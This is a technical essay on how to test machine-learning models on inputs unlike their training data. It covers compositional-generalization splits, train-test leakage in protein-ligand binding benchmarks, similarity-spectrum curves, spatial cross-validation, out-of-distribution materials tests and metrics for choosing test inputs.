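Language researchers have studied the same kind of gap in more detail by training a model on every word and rule it will need, then testing it on combinations it has not seen. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) calls the words and rules atoms and their combinations compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and then have to interpret "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

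They measure the difference between two datasets by their compound divergence. If pₖ is the share of compound k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set, the divergence is

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 × qₖ^0.9.

It is 0 if the compounds are equally common in both sets and 1 if the sets have none in common. The small exponent on pₖ means that a compound's presence in the training set matters much more than how common it is there. Suppose a test set contains two compounds equally often. If they make up 99% and 1% of the training set, the divergence is about 0.13. If the second is missing from the training set altogether, the divergence rises to 0.46. SDCC would change from 0 to 0.5. (The researchers also give less weight to compounds that nearly always occur as part of the same larger one, which the example ignores.)

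Keysers and colleagues used a set of rules to generate 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, so they knew every atom and compound in each one. The model had to translate each question into a database query. The researchers built three splits, making the compound divergence as high as they could, about 0.7, while keeping each atom's frequency nearly the same in the training and test sets. They repeated the experiment with SCAN, an existing set of commands such as "turn left twice and jump" that a model translates into sequences of actions.

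| Network | Questions, random split | Questions, high divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, high divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The random splits provide a control that the rotated digits lack. Each high-divergence test set contains about 5% of all the questions. If those questions were as hard for a network trained on a random split as for one trained on the high-divergence split, the first network's accuracy could not exceed about 96%, but all three networks exceeded 97%. Combinations missing from the training data must therefore account for at least part of the drop.

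*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) describes an algorithm for making such splits in datasets whose questions weren't generated. It divides the examples at random and then swaps examples between the training and test sets. Each swap must increase the compound divergence and keep every atom in the training set at least once. A tester who controls both sets can use this method to create gaps in the training data.

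A tester may want to know which items a model will fail, but a split gives only one accuracy for the whole test set. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, tried to predict which items would fail for models that translate questions into short programs. They broke each program into local structures, which are groups of two to four neighbouring symbols, such as a function and its argument. They expected an item to be hard if its program contained a structure missing from the training set, unless the training set contained a similar one. Two structures are similar if they differ in only one symbol and the two differing symbols tend to appear in the same surroundings. They scored each item by its least familiar structure.

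The researchers fine-tuned four language models on many splits of several datasets. In 93% to 96% of cases, at least three of the four models got the item right or at least three got it wrong. An item's difficulty therefore depended much more on the item and the training data than on the choice of model.

To test their predictions, they paired items that most models got right with items that most got wrong, and calculated how often the first item in each pair had the better score. With the best structure size for each dataset, the result ranged from 78.4% to 93.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Program length did not predict which items the models got wrong. In one dataset, when models failed on a program containing a pair of symbols absent from the training set, their first error came at the symbol completing such a pair 76.5% of the time. For example, when the correct program placed "exists"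 directly under "or", a pair absent from the training set, all four models first went wrong at "exists".

If similarity is ignored, Bogin and colleagues' score for pairs of symbols becomes the plain covered-or-uncovered rule. Ignoring similarity made little difference on most of the datasets, but on COVR, a set of generated questions about images, it lowered the result from 93.3% to 85.1%. They then built splits to test similarity directly. Average accuracy on COVR was 19.7% when they held back a structure and everything similar to it, but 92.6% when they held back only half of the similar structures. On an ordinary split with new program templates, it was 94.6%. Results for individual splits varied widely, but the averages suggest that a gap does little damage if the training set contains something close to it.

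An experiment with an artificial task may explain why. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to map three symbols to one. The first two symbols determine a hidden intermediate result, and that result and the third symbol together determine the answer. Suppose the training data show that the openings AB and CD lead to the same answer whenever the same third symbol follows. A model that has seen AB with X can then work out the answer for CD with X, even though it has never seen that combination. The more third symbols the training data contained with both openings, the sooner the models got such combinations right. A single shared example was not enough in practice. When the test required a step absent from the training data, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50.

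A tester can rank the gaps by how much related evidence the training set contains. If it has no huskies in snow but plenty of malamutes and samoyeds in snow, it contains some evidence that a dog can stand in snow. If it has only wolves in snow, it contains no such evidence, so that gap deserves more test examples.

The categories of a test can also be too coarse to show where the gaps are. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) analyses a small system that works out the grammar of sentences, using SLOG, a benchmark whose training sentences include no questions. The system scored 41.4% on one category of 1,000 questions. When Wei divided the category into ten narrower patterns, it emerged that the system had got all 414 items in six of them right and all 586 in the other four wrong. The successful patterns include "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", where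 the object follows the verb, as in an ordinary statement. In the failed ones, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?", the object has moved to the front, which never happens in the training data.

Most systems' successes and failures probably won't divide so cleanly. Wei's system has only about 81,000 trainable parameters on top of an existing language model, and Wei identified the patterns after seeing the results. But a tester who finds 40% accuracy on some combination can also look for a further factor that separates the successes from the failures.

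A tester who can also look inside the model may have another way to find challenging test cases. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports that interference between a small model's internal features predicted which SCAN commands it would get wrong, at several levels of training coverage.

### Results with newer models

The networks that Keysers and colleagues tested had learned only from the training questions. Modern language models first learn from huge amounts of other text, and they do much better on the same splits. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. After fine-tuning, average accuracy on the three high-divergence splits was 81.1% for Llama and 78.7% for Qwen. Reinforcement learning that gave partial credit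 for the right elements and structure raised this to 83.9% and 80.8%. Rewarding only completely correct answers did almost as well, at 83.1% and 80.5%.

These models still got about a fifth of the questions wrong, while the older networks missed 2% or 3% on random splits. On a SCAN split that requires longer action sequences than any in the training set, the newer models got 12% to 23% right.

It is hard to say how new the test questions were to these models. The fine-tuning set lacks the combinations, but the pretraining text may contain similar database queries, or even the benchmark itself, which had been public for years. For such a model, "uncovered" means only that an input is absent from the data the tester can see.

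Larger commercial models have trouble with new combinations too, at least in some tasks. *COGITAO* (2025) tests models on puzzles that require applying several transformations, such as a shift and a rotation, to a grid of coloured shapes. Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did reasonably well with familiar combinations and with new grid sizes or objects, but much worse with new combinations. They did better when the prompt named the transformations ("rotate90") than when it used codes ("t1"), probably because the names let them draw on what they had learned elsewhere.

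*Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026) shows the same problem in a practical setting, with small language models that plan the steps of early drug discovery. An ordinary split by query can put differently worded requests for the same workflow in both the training set and the test set. When the researchers kept whole workflows out of the training set, the three fine-tuned models produced the exact sequence of steps for only 45% to 55% of 126 requests. Every plan was still in the correct format, so a test that checked only the format would have missed the problem.

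### What happens when developers fill a gap

Adding the missing data to a training set doesn't always help. Cody and colleagues took a network trained on upright digits and fine-tuned it on images rotated by 60°, 75° and 90°. When they used only uncovered images, its accuracy did not rise above the original 27%, 20% and 17%. When they mixed 50 or 100 uncovered images into a random sample, the network learned more slowly and reached a lower maximum accuracy than with the random sample alone.

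The researchers suggest that uncovered images are isolated edge cases, and that a network which adjusts its decision boundary to fit them becomes less accurate on other images. They also measured average accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, most of which would be covered, so the network may have improved on uncovered images and lost as much accuracy on the others. With the relaxed definition, which also includes ordinary images from the same regions, the mixed samples did better than purely random ones.

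Other experiments got better results from filling gaps. In the study of aircraft images that Lanus and Freeman describe, images that filled gaps helped more than random ones when the researchers added them to the original training set and retrained on everything. Bogin and colleagues built training sets from scratch by repeatedly adding an example with a structure the set did not yet contain, and this matched or beat random selection for almost all datasets and sizes. Katragadda and colleagues combined their coverage score with the model's uncertainty. The combined method came first in six comparisons, while an established method that picks the items on which several models disagree came first in seven. Together, the experiments suggest that developers should add the missing cases to a broad training set rather than train on those cases alone.

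Once developers have filled a gap in the training data, they can no longer use it to test how the model handles something new. Suppose the husky classifier gets 40% right on each of its three missing pairings, and the developers add 300 photographs of huskies in snow to the training data. The classifier now gets 95% right on huskies in snow, but still only 40% on wolves in woods and wolves in town. On a test set with equal numbers of each pairing, accuracy rises from 40% to 58%, although the model is no better with unfamiliar pairings than before. Testing it on new photographs of huskies in snow would show only whether the added photographs had helped with that pairing.

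A gap in the training data can lose its value as a test even if no test item enters the training set. If developers tune a model's settings on data with the same kind of gap as the test, they choose settings that suit that gap, and information about the test leaks into the model. Keysers and colleagues therefore advise developers to tune on a random split.

Retraining also changes which inputs are uncovered, so the tester has to sort them again, and the scores before and after are hard to compare. In the experiment with two training sets, accuracy on uncovered images was 30% for the first network and 23% for the second, but the first figure is for 1,337 images and the second for 232. The second score may be lower because the images that remained uncovered were the hardest. A fair comparison would run both networks on the same 232 images.

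To keep an independent test, the tester can hold back whole gaps as well as individual items. If the training set lacks 12 pairs of values, the tester might tell the developers about eight and keep four secret. Higher accuracy on the eight after retraining shows the developers repaired the gaps they knew about. If accuracy also rises on the other four, the model has improved at handling new combinations, provided the added data did not include those four pairs.

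## Varying the distance between test data and training data

The label "uncovered" applies both to inputs slightly unlike the training data and to inputs completely unlike it. With the bins described earlier, if the largest look angle in a training set of satellite images is 19.9°, test images at 20.1° and 29° both count as uncovered. A tester can instead measure each test item's distance from the training data, and choose tests or report results by that distance.

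The usual measure is nearest-neighbour distance, the distance from a test item to the training item most like it. For a test item x and a training set T,

d(x) = min dist(x, t) over all t in T.

In the example, the two images have distances of 0.2° and 9.1°. If sun elevation matters too, the tester has to decide how many degrees of sun elevation count as much as one degree of look angle.

For photographs, text or molecules, the tester first needs a representation, a description of each item that a computer can compare. The choice of representation decides which items count as near. If the computer compares photographs pixel by pixel, moving a husky to the other side of the frame produces a photograph far from the original. If it compares numbers from a network trained to recognise landscapes, all the snowy photographs are close together. A husky in snow is then very near the training photographs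 of wolves in snow, and the classifier gets it wrong because of that similarity. The distance to the nearest training photograph of a husky would be longer and would reveal the gap in the training data, but the tester has to label the test photograph before measuring that distance.

*Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) compares two proteins whose amino-acid sequences are only 53% identical. A program that aligns three-dimensional shapes scored their similarity at 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pockets where small molecules attach were identical. A tester who compared only the sequences would have greatly overestimated how new the second protein was to a model trained on the first.

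### Removing near-duplicates

Drug designers want models that predict how strongly a small molecule (a ligand) binds to a protein. Developers usually train these models on PDBbind, a database of about 19,400 protein-ligand complexes with measured binding strengths, and test them on the 285 complexes in the CASF-2016 benchmark. Even after developers remove the benchmark complexes from the training set, it still contains complexes very similar to many of them. This is a form of train-test leakage, because a model can get a test answer right by copying the answer for a near-duplicate.

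Graber and colleagues count a training complex as a near-duplicate of a test complex if it meets three conditions. The shapes of the two proteins must have a similarity above 0.8. The binding strengths must lie within one unit of each other on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten. Finally, the ligands must satisfy

S + (1 − r) > 0.8,

where S is their chemical similarity, from 0 to 1, and r measures how far apart they sit in the pocket. Identical ligands meet this condition if r is below 1.2, and ligands with a similarity of 0.5 only if r is below 0.7. The researchers found nearly 600 such pairs, which involved 49% of the benchmark complexes.

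To test how well copying alone can predict binding strength, they wrote a program that averages the binding strengths of the five most similar training complexes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, which is competitive with some published deep-learning models. They then removed the near-duplicates, along with complexes that had almost the same ligand and a similar binding strength, which together made up 4% of the training data. Thinning out groups of similar complexes within the training set removed another 7.8%. They called the result PDBbind CleanSplit and retrained several models on it. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the benchmark in logarithmic units (lower is better).

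| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy, a network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, the researchers' own network | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without any information on the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Before the filtering, Pafnucy had the lowest error of any model tested on the full benchmark. Afterwards, it was only moderately better than the lookup program. The last row is also odd, because GEMS, when trained on the original data, beat the lookup program without any information about which protein the ligand was binding to.

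The comparison between networks is less certain because the researchers redesigned GEMS after it also did much worse on CleanSplit, whereas they only retrained Pafnucy.

Of the 285 benchmark complexes, 144 had no near-duplicate in PDBbind. GEMS trained on the full data had an error of 1.483 on these, so its error on the other 141 must have been about 0.88. After training on CleanSplit, its error fell to 1.367 on the 144, even with 12% less training data, and rose to about 1.24 on the 141, where it could no longer copy from near-duplicates. A tester who can't retrain a model can remove the near-duplicates from the test set instead.

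The condition on binding strength makes the filtered test somewhat harder than it looks. Graber and colleagues keep a training complex that resembles a test complex if it binds much more or less strongly, because they want models to learn from such contrasts. These complexes will mislead a model that copies its nearest neighbour.

Other researchers have chosen different similarity cut-offs. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) divides the whole database into 11,513 training, 2,422 validation and 4,860 test complexes. No training protein has a sequence similarity above 0.5 to a protein in the other two sets, but ligands may be up to 0.99 similar, so memorizing ligands can still improve a model's score. According to *HonestAffinity* (2026), the correlations of several published models were 0.10 to 0.20 lower on this benchmark. Because the cut-offs affect the score, some developers now report results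 for several splits. *GRIPHIN*, for example, tests a new model on the ordinary benchmark, CleanSplit and the leak-proof split.

Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, offer a general tool for making such divisions. It works with any data for which the user can supply a similarity between items. The tool tries to minimise the leakage

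L = Σ sim(x, x′),

summed over all pairs of items that end up in different sets. Finding the best division is computationally intractable for large datasets, so DataSAIL first gathers similar items into clusters and then assigns whole clusters to the training, validation or test set. In one experiment on toxicity data, about 50 clusters were enough for a good result.

Binding data need extra care because each item pairs a drug with a protein. DataSAIL drops a pair if the drug belongs to the training set and the protein to the test set. Every binding model that Joeres and colleagues tried did much worse when both the drug and the protein were unlike anything in the training set than on any other split. In general, scores were lower on splits with less leakage.

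An older measure of leakage averages each test item's similarity to its nearest training item. Joeres and colleagues object that it considers only the closest match, but their own measure, L, sums the similarities to all training items and can give too little weight to a single close match. A test item with a similarity of 0.95 to one training item and 0.1 to 99 others adds 10.85 to L. An item with a similarity of 0.3 to all 100 adds 30, although a model can copy the answer only for the first. Clustering will usually keep such near-duplicates on the same side of the split, but a tester should still check the closest matches that remain.

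### A curve instead of one score

Testing at one similarity cut-off gives a single score, which would change with a stricter or looser cut-off. *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing a model at many levels of overlap, defined as the share of test items that have a relative in the training set. Depending on the data, two items are relatives if, for example, they share at least one mutation or more than 30% of their sequence.

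SPECTRA links every pair of related items and puts the items in random order. It keeps the first item, deletes each of its relatives with probability s, and repeats this with the next item still on the list. Suppose bacterial sample A shares mutations with B and C, and C shares one with D. If s = 1 and A comes first, SPECTRA deletes B and C, leaving A and D, which share no mutations. If s = 0, all four samples remain. SPECTRA then randomly divides the remaining items into 80% training data and 20% test data. The researchers raised s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, made three divisions at each step, and trained and tested the model on each division.

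One of the datasets contains 17,474 samples of tuberculosis bacteria, of which 4,963 are resistant to the antibiotic rifampicin. The models predict resistance from the bacteria's mutations. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen resistant sample above a randomly chosen susceptible one. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had an AUC above 0.9 at s = 0 but only 0.5 at s = 1, which is no better than guessing. ESM2, a large network pretrained on protein sequences, had an AUC above 0.7 at s = 1.

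Ektefaie and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, which was 0.86 for logistic regression and 0.91 for ESM2. These areas are similar, although only ESM2 is of any use on unfamiliar mutations. Logistic regression must have done well over much of the range and failed towards the end, because a steady fall from even a perfect AUC of 1 to 0.5 would give an area of 0.75. A tester should therefore report the curve itself, or at least its two ends.

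Performance at the far end of this curve matters to patients. A few common mutations cause most rifampicin resistance, but many rarer ones also cause it, and some of these are more common in particular parts of the world. Commercial tests based on known mutations later turned out to misclassify resistance in large groups of patients in certain regions. Ektefaie and colleagues argue that a curve could have given a more realistic estimate of the tests' performance before anyone used them.

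Existing benchmarks can also be placed on such curves. In a benchmark for recognising distantly related proteins, one standard test set had an overlap of 97% with the training data and a supposedly harder one had 71%. The accuracy of two networks fell by 50% from the first test set to the second. Each test set was a single point on the curve, and neither came close to zero overlap.

SPECTRA deletes more items as s rises, so the fall in performance may come partly from having less training data, as well as from lower overlap. Training on random subsets of the same sizes would show how much of the fall is due to the smaller training set.

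Scores can also differ widely at the same value of s. At s = 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the AUC of one convolutional network on the rifampicin data had standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.10. The researchers traced part of this variation to where the mutations lay within a short stretch of one gene. The network did worse when the training and test mutations spanned different parts of that stretch, while ESM2 did not. Their definition of a relative had not accounted for the mutations' location.

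Pretraining data also matter, as with the language models in the previous section. ESM2's area ranged from 0.91 for rifampicin to 0.26 for a task on the virus that causes COVID-19, and it tended to be higher for tasks whose data overlapped more with ESM2's pretraining data. Benchmark contamination in language models is a related problem.

The full procedure requires 63 training runs, which took an hour for logistic regression and five days for a fine-tuned ESM2. An alternative that requires no retraining is to sort an existing test set into bands by distance from the training data and report the score in each band, though some bands may contain very few items.

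### Matching the distances found in use

A curve of performance against distance does not show which distance applies to the model's actual use. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) reports that models that do well on familiar molecules do not always do well on unfamiliar ones, and recommends choosing the test to suit the intended application. To do this, the tester has to know how far the inputs in that application lie from the training data.

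Suppose a model's accuracy depends on distance as in the following table. The last three columns show how the inputs are distributed in use and in two possible test sets.

| Distance to nearest training item | Accuracy | In use | Random split | Far split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 95% | 60% | 98% | 0% |
| Medium | 80% | 30% | 2% | 20% |
| Long | 50% | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | | 86% | 94.7% | 56% |

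The random split is too easy because almost every held-out item has a close neighbour in the training set, while the far split is too hard because it excludes the familiar inputs that the model mostly receives in use. Joeres and colleagues likewise warn that their own splits underestimate performance when the inputs in use resemble the training data.

Environmental scientists often face this problem when they map something such as biomass. They measure it at a limited number of places and train a model to predict it everywhere else. The measurements tend to be clustered, for instance because some areas are hard to reach. In ordinary cross-validation, each held-out measurement is then close to a training measurement, while much of the map is far from any measurement. Holding out whole blocks of land often puts the test measurements farther from the training data than the places the model has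 to predict.

Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, look for a division between these extremes. Their algorithm starts with the distance from each place on the map to the nearest measurement. For any proposed division into k groups, or folds, it also calculates the distance from each measurement to the nearest one in another fold. It compares the two sets of distances by

W = ∫ |G(r) − M(r)| dr,

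where G(r) is the share of held-out measurements with a neighbour within distance r, and M(r) is the same share for places on the map.

If both sets contain the same number of distances, W is the average gap between corresponding distances after each set is sorted. Suppose four places on the map are 1, 2, 4 and 9 km from the nearest measurement. A random division might give distances of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5 km. The gaps are 0.5, 1, 3 and 7.5 km, so W is 3 km. A division with distances of 1, 3, 4 and 7 km has a W of 0.75 km, so it matches the map distances much better.

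The algorithm first checks whether the measurements are clustered compared with the places on the map. If they are not, it returns a random division. Otherwise it groups the measurements into clusters by location, trying up to 100 numbers of clusters. Each time, it combines the clusters into k folds, putting neighbouring clusters into different folds, and calculates W. Fewer, larger clusters give longer distances between test and training data. The algorithm keeps the division with the smallest W.

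Linnenbrink and colleagues tested this on an invented map of the Iberian Peninsula, for which they knew the correct value everywhere. They placed 100 measurements in five patterns, from regular to strongly clustered, and repeated each pattern 100 times. Random cross-validation estimated the error reliably for randomly placed measurements but underestimated it for clustered ones. Holding out blocks overestimated the error in nearly all cases. The matched division was reasonably accurate for every pattern. Across many divisions, W explained 60% to 73% of the variation in how far the estimated error was from the true error.

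A second simulation, with biomass across Europe, gave less favourable results. W explained only 28% of the variation, and the matched division was too optimistic when the measurements were strongly clustered. The researchers suggest that differences in conditions such as climate may matter as well as geographic distance. A mountain 5 km from the nearest measurement, taken in a valley, may differ more from the training data than a similar valley 50 km away.

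A tester can apply the same idea to other data by collecting unlabelled inputs from real use and measuring their distances to the training set. The tester then either picks test items with a similar spread of distances or weights the results in each distance band by the share of real inputs that fall in it. Only the chosen test items need labels. Neither method works if some real inputs lie farther from the training data than any available test item. For maps, Linnenbrink and colleagues advise limiting predictions in that case to the area where the model is applicable.

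They also stress that a random sample of the places to be predicted is always preferable when available. Within sampling error, such a sample reproduces the distances between the training data and those places, along with everything else that affects accuracy. Matching is for testers who have to work with data collected for another purpose. For maps, these testers can use existing software, such as the R package blockCV.

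### New elements that are not far away

Leaving a named group out of the training data is a common way to make a test hard, but the group may not differ much from the data that remains. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, built more than 700 such tests from three databases of materials. For each test, they removed every material with a certain property from the training data, such as containing magnesium or having a particular crystal symmetry, and tested the model on those materials. The models mostly predicted formation energy, which indicates how stable a material is.

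R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the test values. ALIGNN, a neural network, had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out one element from a database of 146,000 materials. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so in 68% of them. Tests that left out a type of crystal symmetry were even easier, and ALIGNN exceeded 0.95 in all of them. A slight distortion can turn a cubic crystal into one with a different symmetry, so removing all cubic crystals still leaves very similar structures in the training set.

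A few elements caused serious failures, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. R² was below zero for hydrogen and fluorine. To find out why, the researchers plotted the materials on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, and estimated how densely the training data surrounded each test item. They counted an item as inside the training domain if that density was above a threshold.

| Materials left out | Share inside the training domain | Result |
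|---|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | 76% | Much lower R² on the 24% outside |
| With five or more elements | 92% | Lower error than on an ordinary random test set |
| Containing an element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% | Good despite the many missing elements |
| Containing oxygen | 13% | R² near 0 outside, above 0.9 for some items inside |
| Containing hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 inside |

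(The rows come from different databases and models.)

Li and colleagues' figures suggest that materials with five or more elements mostly fall within the range that the training data covers. Other scientists had presented accurate predictions for these materials as a new ability of large models.

The effect of leaving an element out of the training data depends on how the model represents elements. ALIGNN describes atoms by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a missing element can still be similar to elements in the training data. A language model in the same study received each element as a separate symbol. It did well on ordinary test data but was the worst model in most of the tests that left out an element.

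More training data also helped only in the tests closer to the training data. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. For materials containing hydrogen, in the largest database, the error rose fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen. A developer who relied on the easier test would wrongly conclude that more data of the same kind generally improves the model's predictions for new materials.

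Errors tended to be larger where training data were sparse, but some items in dense regions had large errors and some in sparse regions had small ones. Reducing many dimensions to two can place dissimilar materials close together, and a different threshold would change the percentages in the table.

The easy tests also don't show that new materials are generally easy to predict. Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on the 2018 version of one of these databases could do far worse on compounds added by 2021. Nobody had picked those compounds for having an element or symmetry missing from the training data, yet they were much harder to predict than most groups that researchers had picked that way.

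A test item can therefore be novel by a named factor but close to the training data in a representation, or covered but distant. A magnesium compound is uncovered if the tester uses elements as factors, but it usually lies near the training data. As in the earlier example of coarse bins, an aircraft photographed at a steep look angle can count as covered although the nearest training image is several degrees away. A tester who has both measures can sort test items into four groups and compare the model's error rates. Suppose the results are as follows.

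| | Near the training data | Far from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 3% | 28% |
| Uncovered | 4% | 31% |

Here distance predicts failure and the factors add almost nothing to the prediction, so distant items belong in a challenging test set whether or not they are covered. The factors may still be too coarse, or one may be missing, so the tester should check what the distant covered items have in common. If the uncovered items instead failed at a high rate even near the training data, as huskies in snow would, the representation would be missing a difference that affects the model's output. The tester would then choose test items by factor, or try a representation that separates the uncovered items from their neighbours.

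## Dividing a labelling budget between estimating accuracy and finding failures

After sorting the available inputs into covered and uncovered, or near and far from the training data, a tester still has to decide how many to label in each group. Labelling the difficult group reveals more failures, but most inputs in use are ordinary, so an estimate of accuracy depends heavily on them.

### An older dispute in software testing

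Software engineers argued over a similar choice in the 1990s. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes operational testing, in which testers draw inputs with the same probabilities as in use and wait for failures to appear, from debug testing, in which they look for inputs that they expect to fail. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) also counts choosing inputs to satisfy a coverage criterion as debug testing.

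Few companies relied on operational testing. Supporters of Cleanroom, a development method that tries to prevent errors with formal methods, generally skipped debug testing. They argued that operational testing finds each remaining problem with a probability that matches its importance. The testing expert Boris Beizer objected that Cleanroom creates false confidence. Frankl and colleagues thought neither side had proved its case, so they compared the approaches mathematically.

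They asked how often a program would still fail in use after its developers had fixed every problem that the tests revealed. Suppose the program has a single problem, which affects a share q of inputs in use, and each debug test reveals it with probability d. The expected failure rate after T tests is

q(1 − d)ᵀ with debug testing, and q(1 − q)ᵀ with operational testing.

Debug testing therefore does better if d is larger than q. If q is 0.1% and d is 1%, 200 debug tests lower the expected failure rate to 0.013%, and 200 operational tests lower it to 0.082%. If each debug test costs five times as much, the tester can afford only 40, but the expected rate is 0.067%, still lower than with 200 operational tests.

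With several problems, the tester adds up one such term for each, and the result depends on which problems the tests find. Suppose a program has one common problem, which affects 1% of inputs in use, and 50 rare ones, each affecting one input in 100,000. Each debug test has a 1% chance of revealing each rare problem, but only a 0.1% chance of revealing the common one. After 100 debug tests, the developers will have fixed about 32 problems on average, but the expected failure rate will have fallen only from 1.05% to 0.92%. After 100 operational tests, they will probably have fixed the common problem and nothing else, and the expected rate will be 0.42%. Frankl and colleagues call this situation the "debugger's nightmare".

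Which approach is better can also depend on the number of tests. In one of their examples, a program has one problem with a failure rate of 0.1% and 19 with a rate of 0.01% each. Debug testing is good at finding the first problem but almost never finds the others. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.226% with debug testing and 0.250% with operational testing. The two rates are equal after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the rate has levelled off at 0.19% with debug testing and fallen to 0.07% with operational testing.

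These calculations assume that each failure leads to a fix that removes one whole problem and causes no new ones. Retraining a model is much less predictable. For instance, fine-tuning on uncovered digits alone brought no improvement in the experiments described earlier. The comparison still shows why a tester should consider how often each kind of failure occurs in use before asking developers to repair it.

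### Signals for choosing difficult inputs

A tester with a large pool of unlabelled inputs needs some way to guess which ones the model will get wrong. One option is to use the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its possible answers. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, give the formula for a common score of this kind, DeepGini:

DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σ p_c²,

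where p_c is the probability of class c. If the husky-and-wolf classifier gives each animal a probability of 50%, the score is 0.5. If it gives "wolf" 98%, the score is 0.04. With two classes, DeepGini ranks inputs in the same order as the probability of the top answer, but with three or more the order can differ. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% give a score of 0.5, while 60%, 20% and 20% give 0.56, although the top answer is more probable in the second case.

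Surprise adequacy instead compares the model's activations for an input with its activations for the training data. It resembles the nearest-neighbour distance from the previous section, with the model's own activations as the representation. Asgari and colleagues define the distance-based version, DSA, as

DSA(x) = d_same / (d_diff + ε),

where d_same is the distance to the nearest training item of the class the model predicts, d_diff is the distance to the nearest training item of any other class, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. An input at distances of 2 and 4 scores about 0.5. One at distances of 6 and 3 scores about 2, because it lies closer to another class than to the one predicted. A likelihood-based version, LSA, estimates how densely the training data of the predicted class surround the input, and takes the negative logarithm of that density.

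Both kinds of signal can miss confident mistakes. A classifier that relies on snow may give a husky in snow a 98% probability of being a wolf, so DeepGini ranks the photograph among those least likely to be misclassified. The photograph's activations may also be close to those of the training wolves and far from those of the training huskies, so DSA would be low too. A list of interactions missing from the training data would show that the photograph is uncovered, but only after someone had labelled the dog.

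The signals also require different kinds of access. DeepGini needs the model's output probabilities, while surprise needs its activations and the training data.

Neuron coverage also uses activations, but it describes a whole test set. It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates beyond a threshold, much as code coverage is the share of a program that the tests execute. A finer version divides each neuron's range of values into sections and counts how many the tests reach.

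In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues questioned whether such coverage is related to errors. In their initial experiments with natural inputs, which Cody and colleagues quote, a test set's coverage of a network did not correlate with the number of its inputs that the network misclassified. They also argued that adversarial inputs account for the vast majority of possible combinations of values. A tester who tries to reach every combination would therefore mostly be testing inputs that do not occur naturally.

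Cody and colleagues reply that their results with rotated digits disprove the first claim and that comparing two datasets avoids the second problem. But they measured coverage of factors such as the digit and its autoencoder region. They consider this equivalent to measuring coverage of the network's input layer, although that layer receives only pixels, not the correct digit or a region calculated by a separate network. Their results support measuring coverage of the data but do not refute the finding about neurons.

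### Failures found and accuracy misjudged

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 methods of choosing test inputs, including all of these signals. They used 13 networks that classify handwritten digits, film reviews or Android apps, or predict steering angles from pictures of the road. They tested the methods in 30 settings, 17 with shifted data, and with budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels. Ten methods work in every setting and the other five only in the 22 classification settings, which gives 1,640 combinations of method, setting and budget (10 × 30 × 4 + 5 × 22 × 4).

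In the first setting, a small network classifies ordinary MNIST digits with an accuracy of 94.86%. The table shows how many errors each method found there and how far its estimate was from the true accuracy, in percentage points. All figures are averages over the four budgets, so they correspond to 125 labels on average. (The averages for random choice and neuron coverage over all classification settings are calculated from the paper's figures.)

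| Method | First setting: errors found | First setting: accuracy misjudged by | All classification: errors found | All classification: accuracy misjudged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.75 | 0.75 | 15.6 | 1.97 |
| DeepGini | 68.75 | 51.94 | 59.1 | 35.9 |
| Surprise (DSA) | 45.25 | 32.03 | 105.1 | 73.1 |
| Neuron coverage | 5.00 | 1.51 | 8.6 | 13.8 |

In the first setting, DeepGini found ten times as many errors as random choice, but its accuracy estimate was off by more than 50 points. The poor estimate follows almost entirely from the high number of errors found, because Zhang and colleagues describe no weights and take the accuracy on the chosen inputs as the estimate for the whole test set. If the model gets 68.75 of 125 chosen inputs wrong, the estimated error rate is 55%, about 50 points above the true rate of 5.1%.

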